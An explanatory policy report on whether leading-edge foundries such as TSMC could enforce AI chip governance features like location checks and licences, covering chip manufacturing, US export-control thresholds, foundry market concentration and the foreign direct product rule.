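# Leading-edge foundries as a control point for AI chip governance features

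## How an AI chip is made and what a governance feature is

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Most companies that design accelerators own no factory, so they have their chips made by foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies. A very small number of foundries, above all Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make almost all advanced accelerators. Some AI governance researchers therefore propose regulating the foundries. A rule for these few companies could cover almost every advanced AI chip, and could require each chip to include functions that help governments check where it is or how its owner uses it.

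*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that under an AI treaty, states could use supply chain bottlenecks to ensure that all new chips carry a given mechanism. Adding it to chips already sold would require finding them first, through self-reporting, intelligence work and whistleblowers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar argument for a proposed non-proliferation agreement. The newest chips would all come from member states, so those states could require manufacturers to build security features into them.

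The proposal depends on how much of a finished accelerator the foundry makes and understands. Much of the work of producing one happens before the design reaches the foundry and after the silicon leaves it.

### From design to sale

The H100, a data-centre accelerator introduced in 2022, is a convenient example because the American company Nvidia designs it and TSMC makes it.

Designing an AI chip takes years. Nvidia's engineers write code that describes the chip's calculating units, the paths that carry data between them, and the small processors that handle start-up and security. Design software translates this code into logic gates and then into a layout, which specifies the exact geometry of every layer. During this period the chip exists only as files that Nvidia holds, and Nvidia knows nearly everything about it, from the purpose of each block to the firmware (low-level software) that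 will run on it.

The engineers have to draw the layout for one process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more densely packed transistors, though the names stopped matching any physical dimension years ago. The H100 uses a TSMC process from the 5-nanometre generation. Nodes from about 16 nanometres downward generally use "non-planar" transistors, whose channel stands up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. US rules treat this as a marker of advanced manufacture.

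At tape-out, when a design goes to manufacture, Nvidia sends TSMC a layout file that gives the geometry of the whole chip but doesn't explain what each part is for. TSMC uses the file to make masks, the plates used to project each layer's pattern onto silicon. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks, and a set costs millions of dollars. A governance function that needs its own circuits must therefore be in the layout by tape-out. Adding it later means revising the layout, ordering new masks and waiting for new wafers.

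TSMC then builds the chips layer by layer over several months on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Each wafer carries many copies of the same die, the piece of silicon that a machine later cuts out. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for only about 60. TSMC has physical custody throughout this stage and knows the node, the die size, the number of wafers and which company ordered them.

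Before the wafer is cut, a test machine touches probes to each die and runs electrical checks that the designer has specified. Few dies this large are free of defects, so designers include spare circuitry. The H100's die has 144 blocks of processing cores, and Nvidia sells the main version with 132 of them working. The tester permanently sets which blocks are enabled by altering fuses, microscopic links on the die that serve as write-once memory. Identical masks can therefore yield products of different speeds, so the layout alone does not determine how powerful the finished chip will be.

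Packaging joins the die to its memory. TSMC mounts the H100's die on a thin slab of silicon beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplied by memory makers such as SK Hynix. Separate companies package many other chips, and the industry calls them OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). Whoever packages the chip can see how many dies and memory stacks go into it, but needs to know little about what the dies compute.

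After a final test, other contractors mount the package on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. Nvidia writes the firmware and can update it long after the sale. It sells the chips to server makers and cloud companies, some of which resell them, so it quickly becomes harder to know where a chip is. *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, reports that companies used to have employees watch a production run at the factory and follow every sealed crate to its destination, which is expensive and open to abuse.

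According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, neither exporters nor US officials have a reliable way to know who holds an AI chip after export. In one case it describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. No one can count smuggled chips precisely, but even a fraction of that number would be a large gap in export controls.

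### Three governance features

A governance feature is a function built into a chip that lets someone check or enforce rules about the chip's location, ownership or use. CNAS calls this a "hardware-enabled mechanism" and notes that consumer products already contain similar mechanisms. Apple's iPhone has hardware that blocks unauthorised software, and many video games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. The Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a back door that let officials read private data, is a bad precedent.

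One feature that governments could ask for is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a short message (a "ping") and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most 300 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres away. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays. The method can only identify a region at best, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that it is harder to fake than GPS and precise enough for export control. The paper also concludes that chip companies could add it soon and cheaply, using only software.

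A second possibility is a licence that the chip must renew to run at full speed. In the version that CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, and when the authorised amount runs out it slows down or stops, so a smuggled chip would eventually become slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power use, which designers could adapt by adding logic that sets a limit based on the licence. It also reports that on-chip metering still has low technological readiness and no working prototypes. A related idea from the RAND Corporation, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) summarises under the name "fixed set", would restrict a chip's network connections so that buyers could not combine many chips into a large cluster.

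The location check and the licence both depend on identifying the chip that responds, so each chip needs a unique identity with a protected key. The chip holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip without learning the secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that the main danger is an attacker extracting the private key from one chip and using it to sign messages from another. A chip in Shenzhen can then pass for one in Singapore.

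Each of these features has parts that the foundry manufactures and parts that arrive later.

| Feature | Circuits in the silicon | Firmware | Data that someone adds after manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A protected area that can hold a key and sign replies | The code that answers the ping | The chip's key; outside the chip, servers at known places |
| Renewable licence | Counters of operations, and a means of slowing the chip | The code that reads a licence and sets the limit | The licences themselves |
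| Unique identity | Key storage, a signing circuit and the first start-up code | The code that handles requests for signatures | Usually the key, and a register that links each key to a chip |

The last row needs a qualification. A machine often writes the key into the chip's fuses during testing, but some chips derive a key from tiny accidental differences in their own circuits. In both cases, someone still has to keep a record outside the chips of which public key belongs to which chip.

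A foundry could make every circuit in the second column and the finished product could still lack a working governance feature, because nobody wrote the firmware or nobody registered the keys. The H100 is close to this situation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that it already contains a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the chip that can prove to an outsider what software is running, and that this hardware could support location checks.

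The most ambitious design, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls flexHEG, deliberately splits functions between silicon and firmware. It puts the accelerator inside a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra "guarantee processor" that can verify claims about how the owner uses the chip. The processor's firmware can also hold and enforce rules, so governments could agree on the rules after the hardware exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a version that sits next to the accelerator and estimates that it would take one to two years to develop, plus a year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. That is faster than designing a new accelerator. It might also bypass the leading-edge foundry, since a small separate processor probably does not need the most advanced node.

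Security remains the weak point of these features. CNAS warns that designers of commercial hardware security do not usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, such as a government that has smuggled one in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) credits on-chip mechanisms with the most direct view of what a chip is computing, but rates their hardware security problems as severe and unsolved. Deterring commercial smugglers is easier than stopping a state, and the case for cheap software location checks rests mainly on deterring those smugglers.

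### How US rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts controlled goods into numbered categories. Category 3A090.a holds the most powerful AI chips, and 3A090.b a tier below them. The definitions rest on a measure named total processing performance (TPP), for which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives this formula:

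TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in AI. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values.

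For the H100 the sum is short. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the main version, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero, and the rule counts only calculations without it. Half the figure, about 989 trillion, is the right starting point, which corresponds to 494.5 MacTOPS:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

The same chip performs about 34 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, the format used in scientific simulations. This gives a lower TPP of 2,176, which the rule does not count.

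The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies with non-planar transistors. For the H100 it comes to 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. A chip falls into a category if it meets either of that category's tests:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
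| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold. The density test covers smaller chips. A TPP of 4,800 spread over 811 square millimetres, close to the largest die that current equipment can print in one piece, gives a density of almost exactly 5.92. A half-size die with the same density has a TPP of 2,400, so without the density test a buyer could order two instead. Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres fall outside both categories if their TPP is below 4,800, which exempts many gaming processors.

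BIS adopted this structure in October 2023, when it replaced an older version of 3A090.a to simplify the calculations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). In November 2026, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the list of countries for which exporters need a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to the thresholds. The 2026 rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI".

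The rule bases TPP on the highest speed that the chip's designer claims in its published material, and BIS accepts statements of TPP from certain designers that it has vetted or provisionally recognised. Foundries and packaging companies can instead state roughly how many transistors the finished chip contains, which is a cruder measure. Each company thus reports what it is in a position to know.

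### Performance, customer and function

A government can base a chip rule on how powerful the chip is, who ordered it, or what functions it contains. Existing US rules rely heavily on computing power. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, on conditions that include sufficient supply in the United States.

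Other rules depend on who the customer is. Under the 2025 foundry rule, two chips with the same transistor count can be treated differently because different companies designed them. The November 2026 rule applies further down the supply chain, to companies that rent computing power. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule therefore depends on both where the customers are headquartered and how much computing power they receive.

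Functions have a much smaller place in the law. Neither test for 3A090.a depends on whether a chip can report its location or refuse to run without a licence. According to CNAS, BIS asked the public in October 2023 for ideas on exempting chips whose hardware could limit the training of large models. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating as part of the annual defence bill in late 2026, would come closer to a requirement, though a loose one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version in which a "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, so an exporter could satisfy the definition without changing the chip.

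A foundry knows which customer ordered a chip and can estimate the chip's maximum computing power from its die size and process node. It has much less information about the chip's functions. For example, two H100s from the same wafer have the same designer and circuits, but one may run firmware that answers location pings while the other does not.

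## How few companies can manufacture an advanced AI chip

Outside China, three companies can manufacture chips on the newest process nodes: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. TSMC makes nearly all AI accelerators. Estimates of its market share run from about 70% to about 97%, mainly because analysts count different things.

### Three measures of market share

News reports usually quote each company's share of all foundry revenue. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research gives TSMC 75% for the third quarter of 2026, Samsung 6.4%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, 5%. It gives no separate figure for Intel, whose factories mostly make Intel's own processors. TSMC's lead has grown since the second quarter of 2024, when it had 65% and Samsung had 10%. TrendForce, a competing firm, has similar numbers for the second quarter of 2026, with 72.5% for TSMC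 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026) and 5.9% for Samsung (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026).

Foundry revenue includes chips for cars, chargers and household appliances, many of them made on process nodes more than a decade old. A rule about advanced AI chips would not affect those chips, so the share of leading-edge capacity is more relevant. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, makes an informed guess that TSMC has about 90% of capacity at 5 nanometres and below. It gives a range of 85% to 95% because the 90% that analysts often quote for "advanced" capacity may include the older 7-nanometre generation.

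A foundry's share of AI accelerator production has to be worked out from what the chip designers sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses the same unit for the last quarter of 2025, and lists 2.96 million for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC makes the accelerators for every listed company except Huawei, so its share of the total is about 97%.

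| Measure | Period | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All foundry revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | 75% | 6.4% | No separate figure | 5% |
| Capacity at 5 nm and below | 2024–2025 | 85–95% | Part of the remainder | Part of the remainder | Little or none |
| AI accelerators, by computing power | Last quarter of 2025 | About 97% | Negligible | Negligible | About 3% |

The accelerator figures are rough, because most of Epoch AI's confidence intervals span a factor of about two and the list leaves out small designers. Such errors have little effect on TSMC's share, because TSMC makes chips for all the large designers except Huawei. If Huawei's true figure were double the estimate, TSMC would still have about 94%.

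Samsung and Intel have leading-edge factories but make hardly any accelerators in them. TSMC's leading-edge factories also mostly make other products. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. Most of the rest goes into phones and computers. A rule covering every leading-edge wafer would mostly apply to chips unrelated to AI, so a regulator has to give the foundry some way of telling accelerators apart.

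### Who makes the 2026 accelerators

AMD and Microsoft have moved to TSMC's 2-nanometre process ahead of Nvidia. AMD's MI455X combines 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre dies, according to the Chinese technology site Leikeji. *Microsoft Maia 300 leads 2nm race, TSMC's US strategy shifts* (Chang, 2026) describes Microsoft as an early adopter. Microsoft's previous chip, the Maia 200, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process (TrendForce, 2026). *AMD Instinct MI450 AI GPU Will Take The Fight To NVIDIA* (Lilly) reports that Nvidia chose an improved 3-nanometre process for Rubin, its current generation. Tom's Hardware puts Google's newest tensor processing units (TPUs), its in-house accelerators, on the 3-nanometre family, while The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* puts them on 2 nanometres. Both name TSMC as the manufacturer.

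Samsung's best-known customer is Tesla, which signed a contract worth $16.5 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*). Tesla's AI5 chip reached tape-out at Samsung in July 2026, several months after a version for TSMC (Shilov 2026, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*). Samsung may also make an accelerator that Anthropic is developing to run its models. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, names Samsung as the reported manufacturer.

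| Designer | Accelerator | Foundry and process | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell | TSMC, 5 nm generation | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia | Rubin | TSMC, 3 nm | Lilly |
| Google | TPU 8t and 8i | TSMC, 3 nm or 2 nm | Tom's Hardware, The Next Web |
| AMD | MI455X | TSMC, 2 nm and 3 nm | Leikeji |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | TSMC, 5 nm | Epoch AI |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | TSMC, 3 nm | Amazon's announcement |
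| Microsoft | Maia 200 | TSMC, 3 nm | TrendForce |
| Microsoft | Maia 300 | TSMC, 2 nm | Chang |
| Meta | MTIA, second generation | TSMC, 5 nm | Meta's specifications |
| Tesla | AI5 | TSMC, and Samsung at 2 nm | Shilov |
| Anthropic | Planned inference chip | Samsung (reported) | Martindale |
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590 | SMIC, 7 nm | Epoch AI |

The designer in the left-hand column is not always the foundry's customer. Epoch AI explains that Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, while the chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom. A rule that depends on who ordered the chip therefore has to specify which of the two companies counts as the customer.

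Intel has yet to make a major accelerator for another company, and it ordered its own Gaudi 3 accelerator from TSMC. That may be changing. On 18 November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A, Intel's 2-nanometre-class process. According to Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, the customer will use an improved version called 18A-P. Intel has not named the company, so it is unclear whether the chip is an accelerator. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) adds that all eight companies in its title are reportedly evaluating 14A, the next process. Evaluating a process commits them to very little, but the eight include the four designers that account for nearly all of TSMC's accelerator work.

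### Why entry is so hard

A leading-edge factory costs $20 billion or more, and construction has to start years before the orders arrive. When TSMC expanded its plans for Arizona in 2025, it budgeted $165 billion for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. A company loses money whether it overestimates or underestimates demand. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes how Intel cancelled projects in three countries and then ran short of capacity.

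Money doesn't buy a high yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. A simple model shows why yield matters so much for AI chips. If defects land at random, the chance that a die has none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90% when D is 0.1 and 82% when D is 0.2. For a die the size of the H100's, at 8.14 square centimetres, the same change cuts the yield from 44% to 20%. With about 60 dies on a wafer and a price of $18,500, Epoch AI's median estimate for a 4-nanometre wafer, each good die would cost about $700 in one case and about $1,570 in the other. Spare circuitry makes the real losses smaller, but large dies always suffer most from an immature process.

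Engineers reduce defects by running many wafers, finding what went wrong and adjusting hundreds of steps. A foundry with many customers therefore learns faster, and one with poor yields loses the customers it needs in order to learn. Samsung has had this problem. According to TrendForce data posted by Nenni, who runs the industry site SemiWiki, low yields on Samsung's 3-nanometre process drove customers away, and its foundry revenue fell by 3.9% in 2025 while TSMC's rose by 36.1%. Counterpoint Research still considers better 2-nanometre yields the key to Samsung's chances of winning advanced orders.

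Having the newest process technology first does not by itself make a company a manufacturer of advanced AI chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. Those chips were a laptop processor and a phone processor that the two companies had designed themselves.

Designers also face costs when they change foundries. Each foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of files that design software uses to model how transistors on a particular process behave and to check how closely wires can run. A layout drawn with TSMC's kit can't be used at Samsung. The designer also needs new versions of its licensed memory blocks and high-speed connections, since these are specific to a process. The kit for a new process may be unfinished. Mujtaba reported in *Intel’s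 18A-P Pulls in Apple’s Next M Chips* that Intel expected to have version 0.9 of its 14A kit by the end of 2026. Designers normally wait for version 1.0 before they complete a product.

After redrawing the layout, the designer has to buy a new set of masks, wait months for the first wafers, test them and often correct mistakes. Although Tesla planned early to use two foundries, its Samsung version came months after its TSMC version. A company that began this process only when a new rule took effect would probably need a year or more. Most designers instead switch foundries between product generations, as Nvidia did when it made its 2020 gaming chips at Samsung and returned to TSMC for the next generation.

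A designer could therefore escape a rule that applied only at TSMC, but doing so would take several years. To prevent this, regulators would need to apply the same rule at Samsung and Intel, which US law can also reach.

New foundries are unlikely to add much soon to the number of companies that can make advanced AI chips. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state funding, has aimed to begin mass production at 2 nanometres in 2027. Elon Musk's companies are planning a factory called Terafab, but Mujtaba reports in *Winning Tesla With 14A Is A Big Boost For Intel’s Foundry Business* that it will use Intel's 14A process. Even this wealthy buyer has chosen to rely on an existing foundry's technology.

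### Advanced packaging

TSMC mounts a processor beside its high-bandwidth memory using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and Epoch AI writes that virtually all high-end accelerators use it. A slab of silicon under the processor and memory carries connections too fine for an ordinary circuit board.

CoWoS packaging capacity has grown about sevenfold in three years. Epoch AI, using industry reports, puts it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. In 2025 the four big designers used more than 90% of CoWoS capacity and of high-bandwidth memory, measured by value, but only 12% of advanced logic. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year. Packaging is a useful point for regulators to monitor because almost everything that passes through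 it is an AI chip.

TSMC controls most advanced packaging, although it passes some of the work to companies such as ASE and Amkor. Memory comes from three companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Intel offers the main alternative to TSMC's CoWoS, called EMIB, which uses small silicon bridges under the edges of the dies instead of a full slab. 박 (2026) notes in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* that Microsoft is the first company to say publicly that it uses EMIB for its own chips, under an arrangement separate from Intel's 18A-P contract. Mujtaba also mentions interest from Google. Intel still has to show that it can do this at scale, since Chang reports yield problems with EMIB-T, the version that an Intel press release on Zawya describes as built for future high-bandwidth memory.

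If EMIB succeeds, more dies will leave TSMC to be packaged elsewhere, and TSMC will no longer see the finished product. Rules about chip features would then depend more on packaging companies, especially for designs with a separate security processor, which would be joined to the accelerator in the package or later on the circuit board.

### A concentration calculation

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share:

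HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. With TSMC at 97.1% of accelerator production and SMIC at 2.9%, the index for foundries is

97.1² + 2.9² ≈ 9,430

In the same data, the index for the five designers is about 4,820, since Nvidia has a 65.6% share and Google has 21.6%. Both markets are highly concentrated, and manufacturing is almost a monopoly.

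Google is the most interesting case for judging how far Samsung or Intel could change this. TrendForce mentions a reported target of 12 to 15 million TPUs by 2028, and *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) covers an analyst's suggestion that Google may need Intel's factories to meet its goals. The table shows how several possible moves would change the figures for late 2025.

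| Change | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | SMIC | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 0 | 0 | 2.9% | 9,430 |
| AMD moves everything to Samsung | 92.1% | 5.0% | 0 | 2.9% | 8,510 |
| Google moves half to Intel | 86.3% | 0 | 10.8% | 2.9% | 7,570 |
| Nvidia moves a quarter to Samsung | 80.7% | 16.4% | 0 | 2.9% | 6,790 |
| Google moves everything to Intel | 75.5% | 0 | 21.6% | 2.9% | 6,170 |
| Google moves half to Intel and Nvidia a quarter to Samsung | 69.9% | 16.4% | 10.8% | 2.9% | 5,280 |

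Even the last of these, an enormous success for both of TSMC's rivals, would leave the index at nearly three times the threshold. It would also matter less to a regulator than the fall in the index suggests, because a rule would have to cover three foundries instead of one, all of them in the United States or in countries allied or friendly to it. Growth at SMIC would be a bigger problem, even if it moved the index by only a few points.

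### Is the foundry the narrowest step?

The most advanced nodes depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and three foundries outside China buy them to make leading-edge logic chips. Chip manufacturing is therefore less concentrated than the supply of EUV machines, even though TSMC makes 97% of accelerators.

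ASML is well placed to control who can build an advanced factory because it sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, each to a known buyer. But the same machine prints both phone processors and AI accelerators, and ASML has no say in which chips a foundry makes with it. It could help enforce a rule about which countries get advanced factories, but not one about what a particular chip contains.

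Unlike the foundries, designers know what their chips do and write the firmware, but there are many of them. Jon Peddie Research counts more than 100 companies developing AI processors, most of them much smaller than Nvidia. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) includes accelerators from start-ups such as d-Matrix in California, Axelera AI in the Netherlands and FuriosaAI in South Korea, which planned to make 20,000 cards this year.

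A government could reasonably regulate only the four largest chip designers. On the late-2025 figures, that would cover the same 97% of computing power as regulating TSMC, and it would put the duty on companies that understand the governance features. Regulating foundries has the advantage of reaching designers that nobody has thought to regulate. A new designer, or a shell company acting for a banned one, can start up anywhere with some engineers and software, but it can't get an advanced chip without sending a layout to one of a few factories. The foundry handles each design individually, knows who is paying, and can refuse to make the chip. It is harder to say how much the foundry can tell from the layout.

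The foundry is therefore the narrowest step only among the steps where a company deals with each chip design separately.

### The gap that SMIC leaves

SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it makes advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment, which is slower and tends to lower yields. Epoch AI describes the process used to make Cambricon's Siyuan 590 as broadly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometre generation.

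Epoch AI's best estimate is that Huawei produced about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B accelerators and 600,000 of the newer 910C in 2025, together equivalent to about 530,000 H100s. The investment research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, while the US Commerce Department put the total at only 200,000, a figure that Epoch AI suggests may cover only chips made entirely within China. Some Ascend chips contain dies made by TSMC, so Huawei's total overstates how many SMIC can make alone.

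Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of the 910C in 2026. That means between 600,000 and 1.2 million chips, depending on whether one doubles Bloomberg's figure for 2025 or Epoch AI's. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that also uses SMIC, sold about 110,000 of its Siyuan 590 in 2025 and set a target of 500,000 accelerators for 2026. SMIC has limited room to meet these plans, since Counterpoint Research put its factories at 93.7% of capacity in the first quarter of 2026.

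Huawei's output is still small compared with TSMC's. Its entire 2025 production equals about 16 days of Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of that year. But its chips are powerful enough to matter in practice and to meet a US export control threshold. Epoch AI cites a Bernstein report that puts the 910B's total processing performance at 5,120, above the 4,800 at which a chip falls into export control category 3A090.a on that measure alone.

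How much the gap matters depends on the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to find American-designed chips that have been smuggled into China, SMIC's production doesn't matter, because SMIC's chips are already in the country where they are supposed to be. But under an international agreement to limit AI development, China would have to impose the same requirements on SMIC, and other governments would need some way to check that it had.

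Tighter controls may also enlarge the gap. Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold in 2025, the year the United States blocked exports of Nvidia's H20, and four large new buyers joined its top five customers. Epoch AI thinks the ban probably sped up the shift to domestic chips. If a mandatory location check or licence led Chinese companies to avoid foreign accelerators, SMIC would gain business in the same way.

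## Why American rules bind factories in Taiwan and South Korea

TSMC and Samsung make most of their advanced chips in Taiwan and South Korea, and many of their customers are also outside the United States. American export law still covers many of these chips because the factories depend on American machines and software. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under US export law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment to produce it.

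The rule dates from 1959, but few people outside export-control law paid attention to it until 2020, when BIS used it to stop foreign foundries from making chips for Huawei. In October 2022 BIS wrote a version for advanced computing chips going to China.

### Following one wafer

The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces. Under its advanced-computing version, whether a chip is covered depends on how it was made, what kind of chip it is and where it is going.

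A chip can meet the production test in either of two ways:

- It is the "direct product" of listed technology or software, such as controlled chip-design software.
- A factory outside the United States made it using a "major component" that is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software.

The regulations define "major component" broadly, as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. BIS (2022) counts equipment used in any production stage as essential.

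The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply many of the machines that process a wafer of H100 dies at a TSMC factory in Taiwan. If even one of those machines is a Lam etching machine developed with listed American technology, it brings every die on the wafer within the production test. This is true even if Lam assembled the machine in Malaysia or the machine next to it is Dutch. The foreign direct product rule has no minimum for the size of the American contribution, unlike the separate *de minimis* rule, which measures how much controlled American content a foreign product contains.

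The dies must also belong to category 3A090 or a related category, such as computers that contain 3A090 chips. A wafer of phone processors may go through the same etching machine and still fall outside this version of the rule. Because a bare wafer has no datasheet listing its computing power, the 2025 foundry rule sets a presumption about what the dies are.

The destination test is now almost always met. The 2022 version applied to chips going to China, and BIS widened the list of countries in 2023. Since January 2025, the test has been met if the foundry knows that the chip is going to any destination in the world.

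The rule can cover a design before the foundry has made anything, because it applies to technology that a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country has developed for producing a mask, wafer or die. For example, if a Chinese designer uses controlled American software to draw the layout of a 3A090 chip, the layout file can fall under US law.

Many of SMIC's chips also fall under US law, because SMIC uses American machines too. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls. The warning may deter buyers outside China, but it has little effect on SMIC, which the United States has already cut off from much American equipment. TSMC and Samsung comply because they still have a great deal to lose.

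### What the November 2026 rule kept

The worldwide destination test came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule also required licences for the most powerful AI chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but kept it in the regulations for another 18 months.

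Exporters were unsure which rules still applied. According to *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS had to clarify in May 2026 that one requirement had never lapsed. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese ultimate parent, even if the buyer is in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates.

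The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing and a licence exception for manufacturing. Morrison Foerster calls the decision to keep them a major development.

The worldwide scope determines which chips American law covers, but other provisions determine which transactions need a licence, so not every shipment of a covered chip needs one. The following table applies the rules to a TSMC-made accelerator in category 3A090.a, which US law covers in every row.

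| Buyer | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| German company with no Chinese owner or customers | Not because of the destination | Germany is not among the listed countries |
| Malaysian company | Yes | The November 2026 rule added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a qualifying American company | No, but the exporter must report the transaction | An exclusion for buyers with US headquarters |
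| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | The 2023 headquarters rule |
| German data centre that will supply Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP | Yes | The new control on remote access |

The surviving exception, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets private companies develop, produce and store controlled chips without a separate licence for each transfer if the final customers are outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the original text, companies must be able to account for the controlled items that enter and leave each facility, and update their records at least every six months. BIS therefore already makes some permissions depend on record-keeping inside foreign factories.

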